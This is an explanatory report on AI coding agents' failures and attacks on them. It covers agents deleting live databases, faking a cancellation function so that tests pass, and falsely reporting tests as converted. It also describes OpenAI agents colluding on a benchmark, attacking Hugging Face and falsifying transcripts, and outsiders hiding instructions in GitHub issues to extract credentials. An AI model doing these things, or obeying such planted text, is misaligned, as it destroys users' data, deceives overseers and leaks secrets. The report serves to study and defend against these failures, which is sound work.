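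The Decoder reports that Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving another of the company's coding tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

After the December interruption, Amazon began requiring a second person's review before anyone gets access to production, which suggests that a single engineer could previously have given an agent that access. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed another Financial Times report, about a meeting where Amazon examined a "trend of incidents" linked partly to "Gen-AI assisted changes". That phrase could also cover code that people wrote with some help from AI, so it doesn't show that agents had deleted anything else.

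### Cases from the second half of 2026

On 28 July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal website. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, the developer had given the agent access to production to repair the database's structure. Antipov (2026) gives the fullest description in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), which takes its title from the agent's message to the developer.

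The agent was using Prisma, a tool that changes a database's structure through files called migrations. Each migration records a step, such as adding a column for phone numbers. To work out what the structure should be, older versions of Prisma empty a disposable "shadow" database and replay all the migrations in it. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's, so Prisma emptied the live database without asking for confirmation.

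The reset affected all 22 tables, including those holding users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the outdated migration files didn't include them. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site.

The evidence for two later cases is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 project files in 103 seconds in September. The claim comes from a single Reddit post, which its author has since removed. In October, an AI agent with access to a production server deleted the finished edit of a season of the TV show *The Challenge*, according to sources of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*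 adds that the backup system had failed, so the editors had to start again from the raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor". Nobody has said what the agent's job was, and it may not have been a development agent.

### The common causal chain

The four better-documented cases have similar causes. In each, the agent took a mistaken, destructive step towards an ordinary goal. It had the access to carry out that step on a live system, and nothing outside the agent stopped it.

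| Case | Mistaken step | Access | Destructive action | Missing barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Changing data during a freeze | The live database, reachable from development | Deleting records | A technical lock to enforce the freeze |
| PocketOS | Deleting a volume to fix a credential problem | An account-wide token in an unrelated file | Deleting a volume at once through the API | A confirmation or a delay |
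| Amazon | Deleting an environment to rebuild it, according to the newspaper's sources | A role with the wrong permissions, according to Amazon | Removing the systems behind a live service | A second person's review of production access |
| July 2026 | Using the live database as a disposable one | The live database's address and the right to change it | Emptying all 22 tables | A check by Prisma that the database was disposable |

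Some of the mistaken steps were easier to recognise as deletions than others. At PocketOS the agent sent a request named `volumeDelete`, so a rule against deleting things would clearly have applied. In July 2026 the agent ran a command whose name suggests a comparison. An agent trying to follow a rule against deletion could still make that mistake if it didn't know how Prisma treats a shadow database.

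A barrier also has to be outside the agent's control. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) reports that when database tools stop with a warning, they often name the option that overrides it. An agent trying to get a command to succeed can add that option and run the command again. In another case that Madden attributes to this, a request to change one field led to the loss of 87 tables because a settings file pointed to production and no tool checked for this.

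In the two cases with full timelines, the loss was less final than it first seemed, because the deletions hadn't affected Replit's checkpoint or Railway's copies at another site. The Swedish broadcaster had no such copy of its edit. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends on the backups as well as the command, so an agent usually can't tell from the command alone.

### Bad model, bad permissions or careless user?

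People discussing these cases tend to blame a single cause. A reader can test each proposed cause by asking whether the data would have survived if that factor alone had been different.

A different decision by the model would have prevented all four incidents, so the model was part of the cause each time. But Crane was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, and the developer in the July case had a newer one and complained on Reddit that weaker models had never wiped the database. The problem isn't confined to Anthropic either. In *Critical Bug Report*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user describes how Antigravity, Google's coding agent, wiped a Supabase database while running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user had only wanted to fix a problem with administrator access. Buying a stronger model, or one from another company, is therefore not enough protection, although newer models may make such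 mistakes less often.

Different permissions would also have prevented all four. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argues in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* that the agent "guessed wrong with root access", and that people should ask why it had production credentials. Amazon also attributes its own case to permissions. It makes sense to fix permissions first, because a token without permission to delete a volume can't be used to delete one, whatever the model outputs. But that doesn't rule out AI as a cause. A role with excessive rights can sit unused for years without harming anyone, and in Amazon's case, if the newspaper's sources are right, the damage began when an agent chose a drastic way to solve an ordinary problem.

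Carelessness best explains the July case, because the developer connected the agent directly to the live database with broad rights. Crane left a powerful token in a file, and his own latest usable backup was three months old. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a discussion on Railway's forum, one reply blames the stored token and another asks for tokens with narrower rights. Both points are reasonable, but Crane didn't know what the token could do, and Railway has admitted that its process made the broadest choice the easiest.

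Lemkin's case fits less well. The Stack suggests that he should have read the documentation, which would have helped him recover the data sooner but would not have prevented the deletion. He had told the agent to leave everything alone, and he was using a product meant for people who can't program. Such users can't be expected to know that development and production share a database. Amazon's engineers work for a company that sells cloud permissions to others, so their case shows that experience doesn't guarantee safety either.

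Madden suggests another cause, the database tool. He calls such losses "tool failures" because database software has long been designed on the assumption that lost data is the user's fault. He works for Prisma, and his article promotes a new version that no longer needs a shadow database, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. His argument still explains much of the July case. The older version could erase a real database if one address was in the wrong place, and the protection against this was a warning in the documentation.

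### What an agent's "confession" is worth

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent quoted its rules and said it had guessed instead of checking and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and much of the press coverage repeated it.

The model generated the reply as it does any other text, by producing a plausible continuation of the conversation, which included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question. The reply reads like testimony because it is in the first person, but the model had no memory of the computation that led to the deletion. If Crane had switched to another company's model before asking, the new model would have received the same conversation and could have written an equally detailed apology for something it had never done.

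Someone who asks an agent why it broke the rules also steers its answer by implying that it did, since models often go along with what a question assumes. The rule in the PocketOS reply prohibited destructive Git commands, such as overwriting a project's history, unless the user asked for them. A request to Railway is not a Git command, so the agent violated the purpose of the rule but not its wording. Notebookcheck's version omits the word "git", which makes the rule appear to forbid exactly what happened.

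Replit's agent also gave explanations that were unsupported or wrong. It wrote that it had "panicked" when it saw empty results, but nothing in the published record shows that the model was in a state resembling human panic. It also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, although The Stack describes the application as a quickly made pet project. Its statement about the rollback, the only one Lemkin could test immediately, was wrong.

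A confession can still give investigators something to check. In the PocketOS reply, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, which may well be true. The log of what the agent read and wrote before it sent the request would be better evidence. Investigators could also recreate the situation and run the agent many times, changing one detail at a time. If the deletions stopped when the volume had "production" in its name, that would support the agent's explanation. Crane published the request and the reply, but not the steps that came before them.

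The agent's message in the July case was more useful than either confession. According to Antipov, the agent interrupted its usual progress reports to warn that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that the database was gone. The developer could confirm that by opening the database. This prompt report was useful whether or not "I am to blame" describes anything inside the model.

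### Why these cases give no rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Dividing that count by a measure of use, such as the 110 million pull requests that GitHub attributed to agents in September, would produce a rate that means very little, because most of those pull requests probably came from agents with no access to live data, and Cyera's count isn't limited to agents that write software.

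The number of failures is just as uncertain. A developer who loses a test project may never mention it, and a company has good reasons to keep quiet about a larger loss. The public learned of Amazon's interruption because employees talked to a newspaper. Crane's post, by contrast, drew 6.5 million views, according to Notebookcheck. A deletion followed by a dramatic apology is more likely to become public than one quietly reversed with a backup, so the known cases aren't a fair sample of all failures.

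For the same reason, a list of incidents doesn't show which models are safer. Three of the four cases in the table above involved Claude models, but that could be because Claude models had access to live data more often. Suppose one model works in nine million sessions with access to live data and another in one million, and each deletes something important once in every million sessions. The first would be involved in nine incidents and the second in one, although they are equally safe. A fair comparison would need the number of sessions in which each model could reach live data, and a count of deletions that included unreported ones.

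## Do agents keep to the task and the rules they are given?

Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's records during a freeze he had declared. Agents also depart from their instructions in smaller ways, and researchers have begun to measure how often. Such a departure can come from any of three failures, each with its own remedy. Suppose the studio's developer asks an agent to refuse cancellations made less than two hours before class.

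| Failure | What the agent might do | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the task | Apply the limit to private lessons, which have a 24-hour limit of their own | A clearer request, or a question from the agent |
| Cheating on the check | Change a test so that it accepts the faulty code | Tests that the agent can't edit or predict |
| Overreach | Write the limit correctly, then merge it without the approval the team requires | Permissions that block the merge |

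An agent can also cheat without touching the tests. Here the developer has written two:

```js
test("refuses a cancellation one hour before class", () => {
  expect(canCancel({ id: "test-1", hoursLeft: 1 })).toBe(false);
});
test("accepts a cancellation three hours before class", () => {
  expect(canCancel({ id: "test-2", hoursLeft: 3 })).toBe(true);
});
```

An honest function would compare `hoursLeft` with 2. This one only recognises the first test:

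```js
function canCancel(booking) {
  return booking.id !== "test-1";
}
```

Both tests pass, and real customers can cancel a minute before class. Researchers call this reward hacking.

An agent that edits a test may be cheating, or it may have mistakenly thought the test was out of date. The edit would look the same in both cases, but the text a model produces while reasoning can sometimes show which happened. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes agents that reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them anyway.

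### How training can teach a model to cheat

Coding models learn partly through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. For code, the score often depends on passing tests. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) calls this a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for the working code that developers want. If a model fakes a function and the tests pass, training makes it more likely to fake functions again.

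The danger is greatest on hard tasks. Suppose a model attempts a task 1,000 times and cheats successfully 20 times.

| Honest attempts that succeed | Honest passes | Passes by cheating | Share of rewarded attempts that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (easy task) | 882 | 20 | 2% |
| 5% (hard task) | 49 | 20 | 29% |
| None (impossible task) | 0 | 20 | 100% |

The model cheats equally often in each row, but on the impossible task training rewards only cheating. A faulty test that rejects every correct answer would have the same effect.

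NIST, the US standards institute, says that developers must therefore design training tasks carefully, and that several have described efforts to detect and prevent cheating on coding tasks. Cheating may also affect more than test results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in research Anthropic published in August 2026, models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

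### Experiments that make cheating easy

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily write the expected answers into their code or edit the test files. The researchers tried three ways of detecting this: hidden tests, a language model acting as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added very little. A hidden test would expose the faked function above, but a genuine attempt with a bug would fail too, so a failure alone doesn't identify cheating.

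Another approach is to plant shortcuts in a task and have a program detect when an agent takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for terminal and coding tasks, and varies how much the prompt reveals about the shortcut. This tests whether a warning prevents only the cheats it describes or also ones its writer didn't foresee. This matters to developers because a rule such as "never edit the tests" doesn't explicitly forbid faking a function.

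*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step or altering a function that affects the evaluation. The lowest cheating rate was 0%, so cheating isn't inevitable even when a shortcut is available.

A test that contradicts the specification gives the clearest evidence. Suppose the specification sets the two-hour limit, but a test requires the site to accept a cancellation one hour before class. No code can satisfy both, so any code that passes the test violates the specification, and researchers don't have to separate cheats from honest mistakes. An honest agent would report the conflict and leave the test failing. In July 2026 OpenAI accidentally created a similar situation by giving agents impossible tasks, and they responded with something much more elaborate than a faked function.

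### How much models differ

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker compares how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks". It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. The table shows some of these results.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
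| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Faisal reports that Gray Swan counted three behaviors as cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a build cache, which stores files that several teams reuse. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This is closer to overreach than to faking a test, so the table combines two of the failures described above. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also counts leaving the permitted scope as cheating, but Efroni counts only cases where an agent passes a task's checks and violates its intent, so rates from different groups are hard to compare.

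Agents do chores like clearing a cache every day. But a scenario designed to reveal cheating has to contain an opportunity to cheat, and many real tasks offer none, so Grok 4.7's rate doesn't mean that half of its ordinary work is dishonest. Outsiders also can't judge how realistic the scenarios are, because Gray Swan keeps them private so that they stay out of training data.

The sample is also small. Faisal's description suggests that each of the 25 scenarios ran five times, which would give each model about 125 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% would then be one case of cheating, and Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% would be about five. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between these models and Grok 4.7, however, is far too large for chance to explain.

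Cursor trained Grok 4.7 jointly with SpaceXAI, as Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* explains. The training put more weight on problems that take many hours, and both companies report that the model is better at verifying its own work. Better verification helps a model find unintentional mistakes, but it doesn't stop it from taking a shortcut that passes the check. Gray Swan's results don't show that the joint training caused Grok 4.7's high rate, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse.

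Cursor's harness runs both Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Neon, so a developer can switch between them in the same interface, although Grok 4.7 cheated six times as often in Gray Swan's test. Their cheating rates may differ inside Cursor's harness. On CursorBench 4.1, Grok 4.7 scored 48.6%, about 15 points below Neon, and cost over 50% more per task, though the two models ran with different amounts of reasoning. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), other companies' coding harnesses can also run the model.

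### Cheating and overreach in everyday use

Zhang searched 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection and from the research group Transluce's own work. Severe cases of overstating success appeared in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of evading oversight in about another 2%. At those rates, a developer who runs ten sessions a day would see each kind about once a week. In one session, an agent removed a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick. Other agents merged pull requests into the main code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

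Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints from users about misbehaving agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 43.4% as overeagerness, 6.6% as unauthorised access and only 1.2% as test tampering. Test tampering is probably underreported, because users may never look at tests that pass.

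*Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. No agent in these cases effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and routine monitoring could have caught every case.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex that October. The company's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

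Those two weaknesses are worse in combination, because a developer can reverse an unauthorised merge that the agent reports but may not learn of one it doesn't report. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report and adds that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. In that kind of work, nobody is watching when an agent exceeds its authority.

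AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took unsanctioned actions in simulated security tests more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such actions, so the results show what the model attempts rather than what customers would see.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table, so a more capable model can also be better behaved. But the results for GPT-6.1 show that a new version isn't always an improvement, so a team that upgrades its agent's model should repeat its own tests before giving the new version the same permissions.

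### Agents that cheated together

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to exploit known flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given those tasks.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, despite recognising in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR concludes that the agents' main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

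The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One handed out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Others risked their own tasks to run experiments that produced information for the group. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

Much of this effort was unnecessary. The agents had found a way to produce passing answers within hours, but they assumed the scorer would also read their transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) and disqualify them. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The agents researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

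METR's account is incomplete. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts. Because there were so many and they were so long, the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact confidential information, though METR reports that, unless noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

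### Which lessons apply to a shared coding platform

We can't use the number of OpenAI's agents that joined the attack to predict how often a company's coding agents would do something similar, because their circumstances differ. In its test, OpenAI had asked the agents to break into software, and some ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls highly persistent. They also faced the same scorer, so one general cheat would have helped them all. The yoga studio's agents have different jobs and no reason to attack anyone. Agents in Cursor Projects are supposed to share files and messages, so communication between them isn't a warning sign in itself.

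Impossible tasks are much more directly relevant, because a wrong test or a missing password can make an ordinary coding job impossible. An agent that must keep going until every test passes then can't finish honestly. A team can let it do so by accepting an explanation of why the task can't be done as a valid result.

Cheating can also spread between agents doing ordinary work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

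Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Seeing an accepted cheat also affected later work. On a different problem with no shared record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

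This is a problem for platforms whose agents learn from each other's work. If the studio's reviewer rejects the faked `canCancel` function but leaves it in a closed pull request, another agent searching the repository may find it and cheat the same way. Shared notes such as Cursor's Field Guide could spread the method further. Vaid's results suggest that a team should hide rejected cheats from its other agents but keep a copy for human investigators.

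METR's finding about transcripts also applies, since developers often rely on an agent's own account of its work. An agent doesn't need to be good at falsifying records to delete a test and report that it was converted. The developer can find the deletion by comparing the report with the repository's history, if the agent can't rewrite that history.

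## How can outsiders turn a development agent against its user?

An outsider can deliberately make a development agent misbehave, though nobody was trying to in the incidents so far. This is possible because the agent reads a lot of text that strangers can write, and the model receives that text in the same form as its user's instructions.

The database injection that Cursor's Security Review looks for exploits a similar weakness, but programmers have a reliable fix for it. They send the command and the customer's text separately, so the database never runs the text. A language model receives instructions and data together as text. The harness can put a warning around a bug report, but the warning is also text, and the model may not follow it. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, write that models have no reliable mechanism for telling instructions from data.

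In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material that an agent reads, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. Nakibly and Babo found a harmless example in opency, a project on GitHub, where a pull request contains a hidden instruction for automated agents to add three robot emojis to the title. GitHub doesn't display the instruction to people who open the page, but an agent usually receives the stored text, which includes it. If the agent adds the emojis, which its user never asked for, the people who run the project can tell that a machine made the contribution, but an attacker can use the same method to ask an agent for a password.

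### Where outside material gets in

The table follows the stages of development. A package (fourth row) is ready-made code that a project installs from a public registry such as npm, the main registry for JavaScript.

| Entry point | Who can write there | What an attacker could reach from there |
|---|---|---|
| Issue reports and comments | Anyone with an account, if the repository is public | The terminal and credentials of an agent that sorts the reports |
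| Web pages | Anyone with a website | Files and logged-in accounts on the computer where the agent browses |
| Project rule files | Whoever supplied the repository or got a change merged into it | Everything the agent can do, in every task, since it reads the rules each time |
| Packages | The publisher, or a thief with the publisher's credential | Whatever the person or pipeline installing the package can reach |
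| Editor extensions | The publisher, or a thief with access to the marketplace | The developer's files and keys, whenever the editor is open |
| Connected services | The operator, and anyone who can post there, such as a customer with a complaint | The data in that service and whatever the agent's other tools can reach |
| Pipeline logs | Anyone whose code runs in the pipeline and prints a message | The repository, if an agent repairs failed builds |

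Packages and extensions contain code that runs by itself, so a malicious one can copy a developer's keys without deceiving an agent. At the other entry points, the attacker usually needs either an agent that follows the planted text or a flaw in the tool itself. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes such flaws. In Codex and Microsoft's editor VS Code, one malicious file could read a developer's whole disk, and neither company had fixed this by 29 October.

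Outsiders can plant malicious instructions in pipeline logs, because a test can print any text its author chooses and an agent sent to repair the build will read it. This risk is easy to overlook because the logs seem to come from the team's own machines. According to *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, researchers in most earlier studies planted the instructions before the agent started work, while those in newer studies also plant them in the results that tools return during a task.

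The malicious instructions in a rule file can be extensive, as in an October 2026 case that the news site anoni.net describes in *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026) ("A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools"). A file of instructions for agents, written to look like ordinary engineering guidance, turned up in the Downloads folder of a customer of the company Forever Security. It contained instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole computer, connect to the attacker's server and install a malicious package. Codex follows such files only in trusted folders, but a folder becomes trusted once the user has worked in it. Forever's own product blocked the installation, and npm removed the package.

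### Why the combination of powers matters

If an agent reads the studio's bug reports and one contains a hidden request for other customers' phone numbers, the result depends on what else the agent can do.

| The agent's powers | Likely result if it follows the request |
|---|---|
| Read reports and draft replies for staff | A strange draft with no phone numbers in it |
| The same, plus reading the customer database | Phone numbers in a draft, which staff may notice and delete |
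| The same, plus sending replies by itself | The attacker receives the phone numbers |

An agent that can also change code is even more dangerous, because the attacker could tell it to add a hidden flaw that stays in the site after the agent has finished.

*GitInject* (2026), a study of agents in pipelines, cites Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft of the phone numbers. External communication is the hardest to remove in practice, because almost any contact with the internet can carry information. In July 2025, AWS changed Amazon Q to ask a person before running commands that test or look up an internet address, because even those could leak data.

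### What attackers on GitHub ask for

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at agents, and checked the candidates by hand. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal credentials, and 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated task. The other eight tried to falsify the agent's verdict, for instance by stating that a report had already passed review.

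Many of the attackers had prepared carefully. More than half of the attacks addressed an agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only from the project's setup files. In July 2026, one attacker hid instructions in a plausible bug report about Google's Gemini CLI, asking the agent that looks for duplicate reports to expose its GitHub credential. Another attack needed no technical knowledge and targeted a small game whose agent builds features that players request. The attacker hid a passage asking for the requester to be secretly awarded a million points.

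The count is a minimum, because the researchers looked only for hidden text and attackers can also use visible text. It may include some tests by security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that such researchers often use. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 were still online and intact. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so a team that finds an attack should also delete the text.

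Attacks made up only 2% of the hidden text aimed at agents. Two thirds of it was notes that projects left for their own agents, such as one worker's claim on a task, posted so that others skip it. The rate of these notes rose fivefold between June and September 2026. In ten projects, 47 notes recorded an approval or a bypassed check, and anyone who can comment could post an identical note. Nakibly and Babo didn't see anyone copy a real note, but they also didn't check whether the projects' software verifies who wrote a note before acting on it. A team that coordinates its agents this way should make sure its software verifies the author.

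### Four attacks on the supply of software

The next table is based mainly on the affected companies' own reports. The number of Amazon installs comes from TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*, the Nx losses from the security company GitGuardian, and the number of Cline downloads from LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

| Case | Cause | Extent | Main repairs |
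|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | A GitHub token with too many rights | Nearly a million installs, but the planted code failed to run | New credentials and a clean version |
| Nx packages, August 2025 | A pipeline that ran part of a pull request's title as a command | Four hours; 2,349 credentials from 1,079 systems | No long-lived publishing token; a person approves each release |
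| Cline release, February 2026 | A publishing token exposed through an agent that sorted issue reports | About eight hours; roughly 4,000 downloads | No agent for sorting reports; no long-lived publishing token |
| Cursor's extension marketplace, October 2026 | Stolen credentials | About 11 hours; at most 5,000 users | A rebuilt marketplace and new credentials |

Only the Cline case began with a weakness to prompt injection. At Amazon, the attacker used the token to add code to the extension's public repository, and the next release included it automatically. TechRadar reports that the code was meant to wipe data. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a syntax error in the attacker's code stopped it from running.

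Nx is a set of tools for building software, with about six million installs a week. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that attackers stole Nx's publishing token and released versions that searched each computer for sensitive data. Once on a victim's machine, the malware tried to use AI agents there, such as Claude and Gemini. Community members raised the alarm. The attackers later used stolen credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed 82,901 more secrets, according to GitGuardian.

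Nx replaced its token with Trusted Publishing, a scheme in which npm accepts releases only from a project's own pipeline. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports that a flaw in this scheme came to light in October 2026. Nx's other fix, requiring a person to approve each release, therefore looks well chosen.

In December 2025, the makers of Cline, a coding agent, set up Claude to sort new issue reports, gave it a terminal, and let any GitHub user trigger it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) says the Claude agent couldn't change the code or publish anything. But its job shared temporary storage with the nightly release job, which had the publishing credentials, so an attacker who controlled the agent could tamper with the release. The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he published it 39 days later,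 then removed the agent within half an hour. While replacing its credentials, the team deleted the wrong npm token, and a management page wrongly showed that no active tokens remained.

Eight days later somebody used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline calls this harmless because OpenClaw is a legitimate project. LWN quotes the security blog grith.ai, which points out that OpenClaw has full access to the system and that users hadn't agreed to install it. The blog also states that the attacker got the token by planting a prompt in an issue title, whereas Cline's report explains only how that could have happened. LWN's headline refers to 4,000 machines, but that figure counts downloads, and the number of machines may be different.

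At both Nx and Cline, an outsider could write a title that the system would treat as a command. A programmer can fix the Nx flaw completely by making the pipeline treat titles as plain data. Cline had no equivalent fix for a model, so it removed the agent.

The October attack on Cursor showed that stored transcripts of agents' work can give attackers passwords and keys. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier of model training and computing. The attacker used that key to copy transcripts, a few of which contained customers' passwords or keys. The attacker used these to reach some of Cursor's internal tools and then another credential, with which they put a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension into Cursor's marketplace. A transcript can include every file the agent has read, so a key the agent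 reads once may stay in storage for months. The exposed transcripts came from fewer than 0.05% of the users without Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps code out of such storage.

The tampered extension ran as soon as the editor loaded it. It sent details of the computer to the attacker and tried to open a remote connection, as *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reports. According to anoni.net, the connection failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights. Cursor investigated and found that the attacker had placed the copies directly on the marketplace's servers, not published them through Anthropic's official account as early reports had said.

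A worm, malware that spreads by itself, has also infected developers' machines through npm packages. It steals developers' keys and spreads through coding assistants by posing as a connected service, according to Antipov (2026) in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* ("It infects Claude, Cursor and VS Code through a fake MCP server").

### Approvals that came too late

Researchers have found flaws in Cursor that would make a malicious repository or a planted instruction more powerful. Several involve the file that lists Cursor's connected services, because adding a service can start a program on the developer's computer. Where the sources give a flaw's number in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, its table entry begins with that number.

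| Flaw | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54135 | The agent's edit to the file took effect even if the user rejected it | Version 1.3 or 1.3.9; the sources differ |
| CVE-2025-54136 | Approval covered a service's name, so a colleague could later change what it ran | After version 1.2.4 |
| CVE-2025-64109 | Cursor's command-line tool started listed services without asking when a user opened a project | September 2025 |
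| August 2026, no number given | A repository could run commands before the user had decided to trust it | Three days after the report |

Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, says that an attacker would need to combine CVE-2025-54135 with a separate prompt injection. SC Media reports that the researchers told Cursor about the flaw on 7 July 2025, and the security company Tenable confirms that Cursor fixed this flaw and the next one. The details of the two later 2025 CVEs come from INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, in *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) and *CVE-2025-64109* (2025). Mascellino (2026), in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust*, adds that Cursor closed the August report as "informative" even though it had just repaired the problem.

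In all four, the program could run without a valid approval because Cursor's approval step failed or was missing. Other companies have made similar mistakes. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a September 2026 flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Marketplaces had tied each plugin to a reviewed version, but the agents never checked that the code they received was that version. The same month, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws that let a repository's Git settings run commands through seven agents. Four had no fix at the time.

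Even a working approval step depends on the user's judgment. In Amazon Q, a malicious project's settings could run commands only after the user chose to trust the project, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). A developer who has just downloaded a project to work on it will probably trust it.

### Packages that don't exist

Packages carry another risk, even without planted text or a stolen token. A model writes whatever package name seems likely, and sometimes no such package exists. Suppose the studio's agent needs help with time zones and tries to install a package with a plausible name that nobody has published. The installation fails, and the agent reads the error and chooses a real package instead.

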